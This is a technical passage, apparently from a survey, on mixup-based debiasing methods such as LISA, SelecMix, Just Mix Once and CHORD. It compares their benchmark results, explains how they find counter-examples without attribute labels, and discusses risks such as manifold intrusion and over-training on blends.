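There is better evidence that LISA works by weakening the correlation. When Yao and colleagues made all groups the same size, which removes the correlation, LISA had no consistent advantage. It scored 87.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, compared with 88.1% and 86.1% for ordinary training. Plain mixup scored slightly higher than both, at 88.2% and 88.9%.

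A simple classifier was less able to recover the spurious attribute from a network's outputs after LISA than after ordinary training. On a two-colour version of Colored MNIST, it identified the colour correctly 82.9% of the time after ordinary training, 92.3% after plain mixup and 58.4% after LISA. On Waterbirds, its accuracy fell only from 95.0% after ordinary training to 90.3% after LISA.

### SelecMix: a larger weight and a copied label

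Hwang and colleagues' SelecMix uses the same two rules, each for about half of the batches, but it weights and labels the blend differently from LISA.

SelecMix finds a partner for each image in the batch. The first image is nearly always bias-aligned, because most images are, so the partner is nearly always a counter-example. SelecMix then draws λ, the first image's share, uniformly between 0 and 1 and replaces it with min(λ, 1 − λ). A draw of 0.8 becomes 0.2, while a draw of 0.3 stays as it is. The new λ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so the partner makes up at least half of the blend, and 75% on average. In LISA, a counter-example paired with a bias-aligned image makes up 50% of the blend on average, and it is the fainter of the two images half of the time.

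Finally, the blend gets the partner image's full label, called a *copied label*. Hwang and colleagues describe the blend as a counter-example with a bias-aligned image added as noise. If the first image is a counter-example, its partner may be bias-aligned, which makes the blend a diluted bias-aligned example. When 0.5% of the images are counter-examples, this happens in at most one in 200 blends on average.

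#### Why not a soft label?

Copying the label changes nothing for two images of the same class. For two images with the same attribute it matters, as an example with digits shows. Take a red 0, which is bias-aligned, at 25%, and a red 7, a counter-example, at 75%. The soft label would be 25% "0" and 75% "7", and the loss would split in the same way:

loss = 0.25 × (loss for "0") + 0.75 × (loss for "7").

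The first part is the loss for a red picture labelled "0", which is what a bias-aligned image contributes. The total is lowest when the network puts 25% of its confidence on "0". It could do this by detecting the faint 0 behind the 7, but colour is easier to use and almost always works, because nearly every red blend made under this rule contains a red 0. With the copied label, any confidence in "0" increases the loss.

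Whether soft labels make the attribute uninformative depends on the number of classes. With two classes they do, because each class gets half of the label weight in same-attribute blends. But suppose there are ten digits and the colours of the counter-examples are spread evenly over them. With LISA's weights and soft labels, blends of two red images then give half of their label weight to "0" and about 6% to each other digit, so red would still make "0" by far the best guess.

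This problem differs from the one Chidambaram and Ge analysed. A model can infer the mixing weight from the spurious attribute when images are paired at random, but not when both images share the attribute, because it is then the same at every weight. In that case, the attribute can only indicate which class is likely to be part of the mixed label.

#### The two methods compared

Hwang and colleagues compared SelecMix with LISA and gave both methods the true attribute labels, so choosing which images to pair required no guesswork. The table shows accuracy in percent with both rules in use. The BFFHQ test set again contains only counter-examples.

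| Dataset | Counter-examples | Ordinary training | LISA | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7 | 60.9 | 70.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.5 | 74.4 | 83.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.4 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1 | 88.7 | 90.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3 | 32.7 | 37.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 26.1 | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0 | 44.2 | 48.4 |
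| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0 | 51.6 | 53.5 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2 | 65.2 | 75.0 |

In every comparison, both methods did much better than ordinary training, and SelecMix did better than LISA. SelecMix's lead over LISA on Colored MNIST shrank from almost 10 points at 0.5% to 1.5 points at 5%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that staying close to the counter-examples matters most when the dataset is highly biased.

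The larger weight explains part of the lead by itself. When only same-class pairs were used, so that copied and soft labels were identical, the larger weight raised accuracy on Colored MNIST at 0.5% from 49.0% to 58.1%. The copied label's effect is harder to isolate because the weights and the label changed together in same-attribute pairs.

The BFFHQ result needs some caution because, with only two classes, a large weight on counter-examples can reverse the correlation. In most SelecMix blends, unlike in the original images, the dominant face belongs to a young man or an older woman, and the label matches that face. A network could do well on these blends by classifying men as young and women as old. That rule would also be right on every test image, because the test set contains only counter-examples. The 75.0% therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning to judge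 age. The other two datasets are safer evidence because their test sets contain every combination of class and attribute.

### How far should the weights lean towards counter-examples?

Morerio and colleagues tested more directly which pairs to blend, using Corrupted CIFAR-10. They divided the training set into bias-aligned images and counter-examples, using an imperfect estimate instead of true labels, and blended images from particular subsets. All blends had soft labels, with λ drawn from a fixed distribution. They added the loss on the blends to a loss on the original images that already gave counter-examples extra weight. The table gives percent accuracy on the whole test set for four shares of counter-examples in the training set.

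| What they blended | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8 | 46.1 | 40.0 | 33.6 |
| Random pairs (plain mixup) | 44.2 | 39.4 | 37.2 | 35.2 |
| Aligned with aligned | 35.2 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| Counter-example with counter-example | 60.2 | 54.1 | 48.4 | 40.4 |
| Aligned with counter-example | 63.8 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 43.1 |

With 5% counter-examples, plain mixup scored almost 15 points lower than no blending, and blending only bias-aligned images scored almost 24 points lower. As in Hwang and colleagues' results on Colored MNIST, plain mixup did the most harm when counter-examples were most common, and at 0.5% it helped slightly.

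Pairing a bias-aligned image with a counter-example worked best throughout, 5 to 11 points better than no blending, though some of that gain may come simply from using counter-examples more often. Morerio and colleagues did not require the two images to match in class or in type of damage. With ten classes and ten types of damage, evenly spread, only about a fifth of their pairs would be contradicting pairs. Blending can therefore help without the matching rules, as long as each blend includes a counter-example. The experiment does not show whether adding the rules would have helped further.

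At 5%, blending counter-examples only with each other worked about as well on the test set's counter-examples as blending mixed pairs, with 63.1% accuracy against 63.3%. It did worse on the bias-aligned test images. If these make up a tenth of the test set, as they do when every combination is equally common, the figures imply an accuracy on them of only about 34%, compared with 68% for mixed pairs. A network that sees little besides counter-examples apparently learns to treat a dog's usual blur as evidence against "dog". The BFFHQ test set would miss this kind of reversal.

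#### Fixed weights

Morerio and colleagues next varied the distribution of λ, this time using true labels to identify the counter-examples. A wide range of distributions worked reasonably well. The best slightly favored the counter-example, and the worst favored the bias-aligned image. This supports SelecMix's choice to give the counter-example more weight, though the best weight may be lower than SelecMix's average of 75%.

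Work on text has found the reverse of SelecMix's weighting to be best. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) introduces InterpoLL, which blends the internal representations of two texts with the same label. The bias-aligned text keeps between 50% and 100% of the weight, or 75% on average. One of the paper's tasks is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where shared words are a spurious cue for "yes". On a test set where that cue misleads, accuracy was 62.4% with ordinary training, 69.3% with plain mixup, 72.2% with LISA and 75.6% with InterpoLL.

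Korakakis and colleagues also tried three other distributions of weights, including an even spread from 0 to 1, and accuracy dropped sharply. When they reversed the method and mixed a little of a bias-aligned text into each counter-example, accuracy rose on bias-aligned texts and fell on counter-examples.

This need not contradict SelecMix, because the methods train on different data. InterpoLL keeps the original counter-examples unblended and weakens the cue in everything else, while its reversed version keeps the bias-aligned texts unblended and dilutes the few counter-examples. SelecMix replaces nearly every bias-aligned image in the batch with a blend in which a counter-example dominates. The best weight probably depends on which unblended examples remain in training. It may also depend on what is being averaged, because a 75/25 blend of representations inside a pretrained language model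 need not act like a 75/25 blend of pixels.

#### Learned weights

Morerio and colleagues use a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units to set the distribution of λ for each pair of images. It takes the main network's features for the two images and outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, from which λ is drawn. The main network is trained to lower its loss on the blend and the small network to raise it, the idea being that the main network learns most from the hardest blends.

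On its own, the small network produced worse weights than the fixed distribution. Test accuracy on counter-examples was 62.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% counter-examples (63.3% with fixed weights), 84.3% on Waterbirds (87.1%) and 78.9% on CelebA (81.6%). One likely reason is that the small network can raise the loss just by blending images of different classes more evenly, whether or not this reduces reliance on the spurious attribute. An even blend of two classes has a 50/50 soft label, for which the loss cannot fall below 0.69, compared with 0.20 for a 95/5 label.

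Morerio and colleagues corrected this with a penalty that pulls the bias-aligned image's average weight towards the share of counter-examples in the data, for example towards 5% if counter-examples make up 5% of the data. They gave the penalty very little influence. Making it 100 times stronger made all three results worse than using no penalty, which is another sign that the weights can favour counter-examples too much.

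With the mild penalty, learned weights beat fixed ones, but not by much:

| Test images | Fixed weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, counter-examples | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Waterbirds, counter-examples | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| CelebA, counter-examples | 81.6 | 82.1 |
| BAR (photographs of six actions), all | 64.3 | 64.8 |

The gains from learned weights range from 0.5 to 1.3 points. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy with learned weights had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points over five runs, so even the largest gain barely exceeds the normal variation between runs. Switching from random pairs to pairs with one counter-example raised accuracy on the same test images by 21 points.

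## How are counter-examples found when nobody has labelled the spurious attribute?

LISA requires a background label for every training image, and the comparison between LISA and SelecMix supplied these labels to both methods. Outside benchmarks, people rarely record the background, and often nobody knows which attribute is spurious. Most methods for this situation assume that a network learns the spurious attribute before it learns the object. If so, an image that the network misclassifies early in training is probably a counter-example.

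One reason to trust this assumption is that Nam and colleagues found that an attribute does harm only when it is easier to learn than the class. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) adds that the correlation must also be strong enough. On this view the assumption is safe, because the attribute does no harm in cases where the assumption fails.

Besides the theorem of Fazla and Hashemi, a theoretical result in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) supports this idea for two-layer networks. If most images of a class share an attribute that is less noisy, relative to its strength, than the object, the network's output on most of that class soon depends almost entirely on the attribute. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses the idea. After one pass through a set of coloured digits, its network gave predictions that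 closely matched the colours.

### Collecting the errors of a first network

Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, in *Just Mix Once* (2021), turned the assumption into a simple blending method. They borrowed the first half from Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a network briefly, collects the training images it misclassifies, and shows those images more often to a second network. Just Mix Once collects the same *error set* but blends the images in it:

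1. Train a network in the ordinary way and stop early, after 40 passes through the data on Waterbirds and after one on CelebA.
2. Put every training image that it misclassifies into the error set.
3. Train a new network on blends of an image from the error set with an image of the same class from outside it.

The error set only roughly matches the true counter-examples. After 40 passes on Waterbirds, it held 115 of the 240 counter-examples and 153 other images. Worst-group accuracy still reached 87.5%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. When Giannone and colleagues replaced the error set with the true counter-examples, worst-group accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.6% on CelebA but fell slightly on Waterbirds, to 86.1%. Perhaps the counter-examples that the first network already classified correctly were less useful for training the second one.

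The method is more sensitive to when the first network stops training. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, when the final network is chosen by average accuracy and when it is chosen by worst-group accuracy. Only the second requires attribute labels.

| Passes before stopping | Final network chosen by average accuracy | Final network chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
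| 10 | 39.7 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 72.7 | 84.4 |
| 40 | 81.8 | 87.5 |
| 60 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| 100 | 69.0 | 81.3 |

If training stops too early, the network still misclassifies many ordinary images, but if it stops too late, the network has begun to memorise the counter-examples, which then drop out of the error set. For their main results, Giannone and colleagues used a small validation set with attribute labels to choose when to stop, so the method still needs those labels, though for far fewer images.

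### Keeping a record across training

Morerio and colleagues tried two ways of splitting the training set. The simpler one is like an error set, but training stops at a chosen accuracy instead of after a chosen number of passes. If training stops when the network classifies 85% of the training images correctly, the 15% it misclassifies are treated as counter-examples.

Their preferred version, called *prediction history*, avoids relying on a single moment. After every pass, it records which images the network classified correctly. Every five passes, it also adjusts how much each image counts in training. All weights start at 1. If s is the number of correct predictions for an image in the last five passes, the new weight is

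c_new = c_old − (1 − (s + 1)/5),

kept between 0 and 1. An image that the network got right at least four times keeps its full weight. One that it got wrong every time falls to 0.2 after five passes and to 0 after ten, and from then on has no influence on training. The network therefore has little chance to memorise the counter-examples, which is what spoils a late error set. At the end, the images that the network has never classified correctly count as counter-examples.

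Morerio and colleagues tested how much the split matters by training the same blending method, with learned weights, on four splits of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The table shows percent accuracy on the whole test set for four shares of counter-examples in the training set.

| Split | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split (ordinary training) | 45.2 | 30.2 | 22.7 | 17.9 |
| Random | 50.3 | 40.4 | 29.7 | 21.5 |
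| Errors at one moment | 60.9 | 54.4 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| Prediction history | 64.6 | 57.2 | 50.6 | 43.7 |
| Perfect | 66.3 | 59.4 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

With 5% counter-examples, splitting the data by prediction history came within 2 points of a perfect split, while a random split was 16 points below it. At 0.5%, the gap between prediction history and a perfect split grew to more than 5 points. Even the random split beat ordinary training throughout, so part of the gain does not depend on finding counter-examples. Morerio and colleagues attribute that part to the regularising effect of blending.

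The splits were also less accurate than they appear from their scores. Morerio and colleagues graded them by F1, which combines the share of counter-examples found with the share of flagged images that really are counter-examples. When counter-examples made up 0.5% of the data, prediction history scored 0.59 and the random split scored 0.32. But random guessing cannot score above about 0.01 on a group that small, so these scores must be averages over both groups. In that case, 0.59 means only about 0.2 for the counter-examples, which is roughly what a method would score if it found all of them but also flagged nine bias-aligned images for each one. Training on this split still more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary training, probably because even a pool with one counter-example in ten has a far higher share of them than the original data.

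The method did no harm on the standard CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no planted spurious attribute. Accuracy there rose from 92.9% to 94.0%.

### SelecMix's auxiliary model

SelecMix does not sort the images into two groups. It needs to know which images are alike in the spurious attribute, so Hwang and colleagues train an auxiliary model to measure similarity. The model turns each image i into a list of numbers z_i, called an *embedding*, which they scale to length 1. The product z_i·z_k is then large when the model treats images i and k as alike. Within a batch, define

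p_ik = exp(z_i·z_k / τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j / τ).

For a given image i, these values add up to 1 over all the other images in the batch, so p_ik measures how close image k is compared with the rest. The setting τ, which Hwang and colleagues fix at 0.2, controls how strongly the closest images dominate. The *supervised contrastive loss* is

L_SC = −Σ_i (1/|P_i|) Σ_{k∈P_i} log p_ik,

where P_i is the set of other images in the batch with the same label as image i. Minimising it pulls images of the same class together.

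At first, the easiest way to do this on coloured digits is by colour. The red 0s form a cluster and the rare blue 0 stays outside it. As training continues, the model learns shapes as well and pulls the blue 0 in, after which distance no longer reveals the colour. Hwang and colleagues slow this down with a *generalised* version of the loss:

L_GSC = −Σ_i (1/|P_i|) Σ_{k∈P_i} p̂_ik^q log p_ik, with q = 0.7.

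Here p̂_ik has the same value as p_ik, but training treats it as a constant, so it only sets how much each pair counts. Suppose p_ik is 0.1 for two red 0s and 0.001 for a red 0 and a blue 0. The weights are 0.1^0.7 ≈ 0.2 and 0.001^0.7 ≈ 0.008, so the pair that already looks alike counts 25 times as much. Training therefore keeps tightening the clusters that formed first, and images outside them have little effect. The auxiliary model in LfF weights single images in the same way.

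The auxiliary model and the main network train at the same time. For each batch, SelecMix picks one of its two rules at random and uses it to choose a partner for every image. The partner is either the *least* similar image in the batch with the same label or the *most* similar one with a different label. SelecMix then blends the two images, giving the partner the larger weight, and assigns the partner's label to the result.

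#### Results on the benchmarks

The table compares SelecMix with LfF and DFA. DFA, the method of Lee and colleagues, separates attribute from object inside the network and swaps attributes between images. The last column repeats SelecMix's accuracy when it has the true attribute labels. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Counter-examples | Ordinary training | LfF | DFA | SelecMix | SelecMix, true attribute |
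|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7 | 63.9 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 50.5 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.4 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3 | 29.4 | 30.0 | 38.1 | 37.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 26.1 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 47.7 | 48.4 |
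| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0 | 51.0 | 49.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2 | 65.6 | 61.6 | 71.6 | 75.0 |

SelecMix beat LfF and DFA in every comparison. On the two artificial datasets, it did about as well without attribute labels as with them. ReBias, which was designed for colour and texture, beat SelecMix on Colored MNIST at every share of counter-examples, reaching 96.9% accuracy when they made up 5% of the training images. On the other datasets, ReBias barely improved on ordinary training.

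Hwang and colleagues also measured how well the auxiliary model had captured the attribute by fitting a simple classifier to its embeddings. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, this classifier identified the type of damage correctly 95% of the time when counter-examples made up 0.5% of the data, and 87% of the time when they made up 5%. With embeddings from LfF's auxiliary model, the figures were 77% and 56%.

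On BFFHQ, the classifier identified gender correctly only 59% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Yet SelecMix gained 15 points over ordinary training there. The search needs only the top and bottom of the similarity ranking, so it may work even with a poor similarity measure. Much of the gain may also have come from something other than finding counter-examples.

#### Many batches contain nothing to find

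The search covers only the current batch, so even a good auxiliary model cannot find counter-examples if the batch contains none. Hwang and colleagues do not discuss this limit, but we can estimate its effect from their batch sizes. If a share q of the training images are counter-examples, a random batch of B images contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^B. At q = 0.5%, this is about 72% for the batches of 256 used for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 27% for the batches of 64 used for BFFHQ.

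Suitable partners are rarer than counter-examples in general. For a red 0, a suitable partner is either a 0 in another colour or another digit in red. If the counter-examples are spread evenly across ten digits and ten colours, about a tenth of them fit each description. The chance that the other 255 images include at least one of a given kind is about 12% at q = 0.5% and about 72% at q = 5%. For a young woman in BFFHQ, the chance that the batch of 64 contains a young man is about 15%, if the counter-examples are split evenly between the two classes.

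The search returns an image even when there is no suitable partner. Under the same-class rule, a red 0 gets another red 0, perhaps an oddly drawn one, and the blend is a red 0 labelled "0". Under the other rule, if most 6s are orange, the red 0 might get an orange 6, and the blend is mostly orange and labelled "6". In both cases colour still predicts the label, so the blend acts as a bias-aligned example.

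By this calculation, most SelecMix blends contain no counter-example when counter-examples make up 0.5% of the training images. Still, a counter-example is the dominant image in up to 12% of SelecMix blends, compared with 0.5% under random pairing. These blends are less varied than the 12% suggests, because a batch of 256 contains about 25 images of each digit, and if one of the 0s is blue, SelecMix will pair nearly all the other 0s with it.

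### Wrong labels look like counter-examples

An early network also misclassifies images with wrong labels. If someone has labelled a red 0 as a 7, a network that relies on colour will classify it as a 0, and the image will end up in the error set. SelecMix's search has the same weakness, because the red image is the least similar to the others labelled "7".

Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counter-examples, assigning random labels to 0.5% to 5% of the training images. At 5%, about 4.5% of the images are mislabelled, so they outnumber the counter-examples by more than four to one. SelecMix still outperformed the methods they compared it with. They suggest this is because mixup itself makes networks more robust, but they did not test that explanation separately.

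Researchers who work on label noise treat a disagreement between a network's prediction and the given label as a possible labelling mistake, rather than as a sign of a counter-example. *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a different method despite the name, trains networks on part of the data and uses them to predict the labels of the rest. When a prediction disagrees with the given label, it blends the image with one judged reliable and divides the label between the given class and the predicted one. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, accuracy at the end of training was 91.0%, compared with 69.5% for plain mixup and 64.9% without mixup.

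Those datasets have no planted spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, a network that relied on the background would predict "landbird" for a waterbird in a forest, and SelectMix would then move part of the label to "landbird". That would strengthen the correlation that SelecMix is meant to weaken. A disagreement between prediction and label doesn't show which method is appropriate, so anyone using either one needs some idea of whether wrong labels or misleading backgrounds are the bigger problem.

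### When the attribute is not learned first

Hwang and colleagues warn that the assumption may be false and that it is unclear how to tell in advance. In the worst case, they say, their method could make a network rely *more* on the spurious attribute. They also point out that their benchmarks are built in a way that makes the assumption true.

The method can backfire if the auxiliary model learns the object instead of the colour. The images that look out of place in their class are then those with an unusual or unclear object, such as a badly drawn 0. If most of these are still red, the method gives extra influence to images in which colour is a better guide than shape.

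Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) showed that this kind of failure occurs in practice in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. They began with a version of Colored MNIST in which the task is to tell low digits from high ones and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The digit therefore predicts the label 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training. LfF and JTT suit this setting because they target the second-easiest feature, which here is the digit. They then made the digit the better predictor, and both methods failed because they steered the network away from the easiest feature, which was now the right one.

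This result is compatible with Nam and colleagues' argument that an attribute harder to learn than the object does no harm under ordinary training, but it shows that applying the repair can be unsafe even when there is no harm to repair. An attribute about as hard to learn as the object is a more serious problem, because it may both do harm and be difficult to detect.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied this case with artificial data whose difficulty they could control. They found that even a spurious feature almost as complex as the true one considerably slowed learning of the true one. In their theory, this happens because once part of the network has learned a spurious feature that matches the class in a share p of the data, the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the true feature shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of its normal strength. At p = 0.95 that is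 19%, whether the spurious feature was easy or hard to learn.

How well the error set works depends on how the network learns the two features. With one type of feature, the network learned the spurious one suddenly and early, and JTT found the counter-examples well. With another type, which networks learn gradually, both features developed at the same time. Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between each error set and the true counter-examples as the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either. For the gradual features, this score stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped training the first network.

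They then built an image dataset with the same property, called Hard Domino. Each example combines a photograph of a cat or dog, which determines the class, with one of a truck or car, which matches the class 95% of the time. When their results are converted to accuracy on balanced data, a network trained without the correlation scores about 85%, and one trained ordinarily with the correlation scores about 69%. The four debiasing methods they tried all scored lower than ordinary training, at between 39% and 58%.

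So an attribute can do a lot of harm even if the network doesn't clearly learn it before the object, and methods that rely on the order of learning can then make matters worse. Qiu and colleagues did not test blending, but Just Mix Once would start from the same poor error sets. They also found that networks pretrained on a large photo collection were much less sensitive to the spurious feature. Since most people start from such networks, failures as bad as the one on Hard Domino may be less common in practice.

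### Newer methods rely less on a single signal

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to separate counter-examples from images that are difficult for other reasons. Fazla and Hashemi give each image two difficulty scores, one for the attribute and one for the object. They first train a network to depend on the attribute by setting each image's weight to exp(−loss/median loss) after every pass. An image with almost no loss keeps a weight near 1, while one with five times the median loss falls to 0.007. They then freeze this network and train a second one to add what the first is missing. An image's score for each network is its total loss over training. In bird photos where the background is the spurious attribute, a common bird on an unusual background should score high only on the attribute, and a strange-looking bird on its usual background only on the object. The method still assumes that a network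 learns the attribute before the object.

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) looks at how images cluster in a network's features instead, and uses no attribute labels even for validation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, go further with a method called CHORD, which draws on several networks. Their reasoning is that an attribute hidden among other differences in one network's features may stand out in another's. CHORD works as follows:

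1. Take the biased network and, for photographs, up to six others that researchers have pretrained in different ways.
2. In each network's features, find the average of every class, and flag the images that lie closer to another class's average than to their own.
3. Go back to the biased network and shrink the features in which flagged and unflagged images differ.
4. Keep a flagged image only if the biased network had also placed it nearer the wrong class, and the shrinking moves it back to its own.
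5. Retrain the last layer of the biased network, showing it the kept images more often.

Worst-group accuracy reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. On CelebA, the biased network's features alone gave 84.3%, and replacing the six pretrained networks' splits with random ones gave 75.3%, so the other networks contributed information. The Waterbirds figure needs a caveat because counter-examples, though rare in the training set, are common in the validation set, which CHORD uses both to find them and to retrain the last layer. Sagawa and colleagues built the validation set with as many birds on the wrong background as on the right one.

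Neither CHORD nor Fazla and Hashemi's method blends images, so it is untested whether their better identification of counter-examples would also produce better blends. CHORD avoids the question of which feature the network learned first, because it examines a fully trained network. But it can keep only images that this network places nearer the wrong class, and it works only if the network has learned enough about the object for a new last layer to use.

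## Does averaging images with conflicting labels damage the learning of shape?

Averaging an image with a well-chosen counter-example puts two objects into one picture. If the objects belong to different classes, the network must learn, for example, what a 7 looks like from a picture that also contains a faint 0. It might then learn less about shape than it would from an ordinary picture, even if it learns to rely less on colour.

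### Why colours merge but outlines do not

Pixel values store colour, so averaging red and blue gives purple, as in the earlier example of the two zeros. An outline depends on where the brightness changes, and averaging pixel values does not average those positions.

For example, two images, A and B, might each contain a row of eight pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The object starts after the second pixel in A and after the fifth in B.

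| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blend, 0.7 A + 0.3 B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One edge in between | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If outlines averaged the way colours do, the blend would have one edge at about 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, as in the last row. Instead it has two edges, a step of 0.7 after the second pixel and a step of 0.3 after the fifth, like a double exposure in photography. This holds for any two images. If D lists the differences between neighbouring pixels, then

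D(λa + (1 − λ)b) = λD(a) + (1 − λ)D(b),

so every edge of both images survives, weakened in proportion to its image's weight. Two edges merge into one of full strength only if they are in the same place.

Averaging two images of the same class also produces a double outline, but both outlines fit the label. When the classes differ, the effect depends on how the blend is labelled. With a copied label, the network has to ignore the fainter outline, while with a soft label it has to estimate the relative strength of the two outlines.

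Averaging leaves the shape in the picture. At SelecMix's average weights, the main object keeps three quarters of its contrast, and training on cluttered images might even help a network. Averaging also affects the attribute and the object most differently when the attribute is a colour. Forests and lakes have outlines too, so blending a landbird image with a waterbird image overlays the trees and waves as well as the birds.

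### When a blend looks like a third class

Sometimes two outlines together form a different object. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) shows 50/50 blends of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 that look like an 8. Mixup labels such a blend half "1" and half "5", although similar real images are labeled "8".

Guo and colleagues call this *manifold intrusion*. The "manifold" is the set of all valid images, each with exactly one correct label. Most blends fall outside this set, where no label is right or wrong, so mixup can assign one. An intrusion is a blend that falls inside the set. The network then gets two labels for the same picture, a full one from the real data and a soft one from mixup, and it cannot match both. They conclude that this causes underfitting, meaning that the network fits even its training data poorly.

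The experiments show that mixup can do harm, but they don't show that intrusion is the cause. With mixup's default setting, the error rate rose on four of eight datasets. On handwritten digits it rose from 0.52% to 0.57%, which is only five more mistakes in 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 5.53% to 4.24% with the full training set but rose from 7.68% to 7.88% with a fifth of the set. Blends of photographed objects rarely look like a third kind of object, so something else probably explains the rise on CIFAR-10.

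Guo and colleagues also built a version of mixup that learns the mixing weights, using a second network trained to distinguish blends from real images. This version had lower error than ordinary training and plain mixup on all eight datasets. On handwritten digits, the learned weights averaged almost exactly one half, and the second network distinguished blends from real digits with hardly any error. This suggests that the 1 and 5 that make an 8 are an exception. Most even blends of two digits look like two grey digits on top of each other.

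Later papers repeat the warning. *IPMix* (2023) uses the same example of 1 and 5, and *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) adds that blends can conflict with one another, for example when two different pairs produce similar pictures with different labels.

For debiasing, the question is which pairs run this risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, compare the class that the blend really looks like with the class of the image that has the larger weight. They call the label noisy if the two differ. There are three cases:

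- If the blend looks like a class that neither image belongs to, the label is always wrong.
- If the images have different labels and the blend looks like one of them, the label may be wrong, depending on the mixing weight.
- If the images share a label and the blend still looks like that class, the label is right.

This definition applies to SelecMix's copied label. A red 7 at 51% over a red 0 at 49% gets the full label "7", even if the 0 has thicker strokes and stands out more. Same-label blends avoid this problem, and Guo and colleagues expect them to cause fewer intrusions, but they can still cause some. For example, if class A contained one-pixel images with the values 0 and 1, and class B contained one with the value 0.5, an even blend of the two A images would be identical to the B image.

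### Training on blends for too long

Liu and colleagues also found that mixup can become harmful late in training. They trained a standard network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes with no other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes, while the training loss kept falling. Ordinary training showed no such decline in accuracy. The decline started earlier with less training data and much later with random cropping and flipping.

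Their explanation is that the network first learns the pattern common to most blends and later fits the wrong labels among them. They worked this out for a simple regression model trained by gradient descent. In the simplest case, and leaving out constants, the upper limit on the model's excess error is

A·e^(−2s) + B·(1 − e^(−s))².

Here, s is the training time multiplied by the learning speed, A measures how much there is to learn, and B measures the label noise. The first term shrinks as the model learns, and the second grows as it fits the noise. If A and B are equal, the limit halves by s = 0.69 and then rises back to its starting value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a regression model may not fully explain what happens in classification.

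Switching from mixup back to ordinary training at the right moment prevented the decline. Switching too early lost some of the benefit, and switching too late did not undo the damage. Zou and colleagues also got better results by stopping mixup partway through training.

No one seems to have checked whether SelecMix has this problem. In its main version, the network trains only on blends, for 200 passes on Colored MNIST and BFFHQ and 300 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The reported results are each run's best test accuracy, so they would not show a late decline. The decline might even come early, because nearly all the useful blends draw on a few hundred counter-examples.

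Training only on blends can by itself hurt performance. In a medical imaging experiment from *GeMix* (2025), a network scored about 0.89 out of 1 after training on real images, 0.60 after training on mixup blends alone and 0.90 after training on both. SelecMix is less extreme because one in five of its blends contains less than 10% of the fainter image and so is almost an ordinary picture.

### Do networks trained with mixup recognise shapes less well?

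A search found no debiasing papers that test shape recognition after training with mixup, and none that clearly claim mixup harms it. Hwang and colleagues describe the fainter image as noise but do not test whether it affects how well the network learns shape.

*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) comes closest to answering this question. It compares plain mixup with background mixup, which uses masks to separate objects from their backgrounds. Background mixup did best overall on damaged photographs, particularly those with simulated weather or digital damage. The paper says these require more understanding of shape, but it infers this from the type of damage and does not measure shape recognition.

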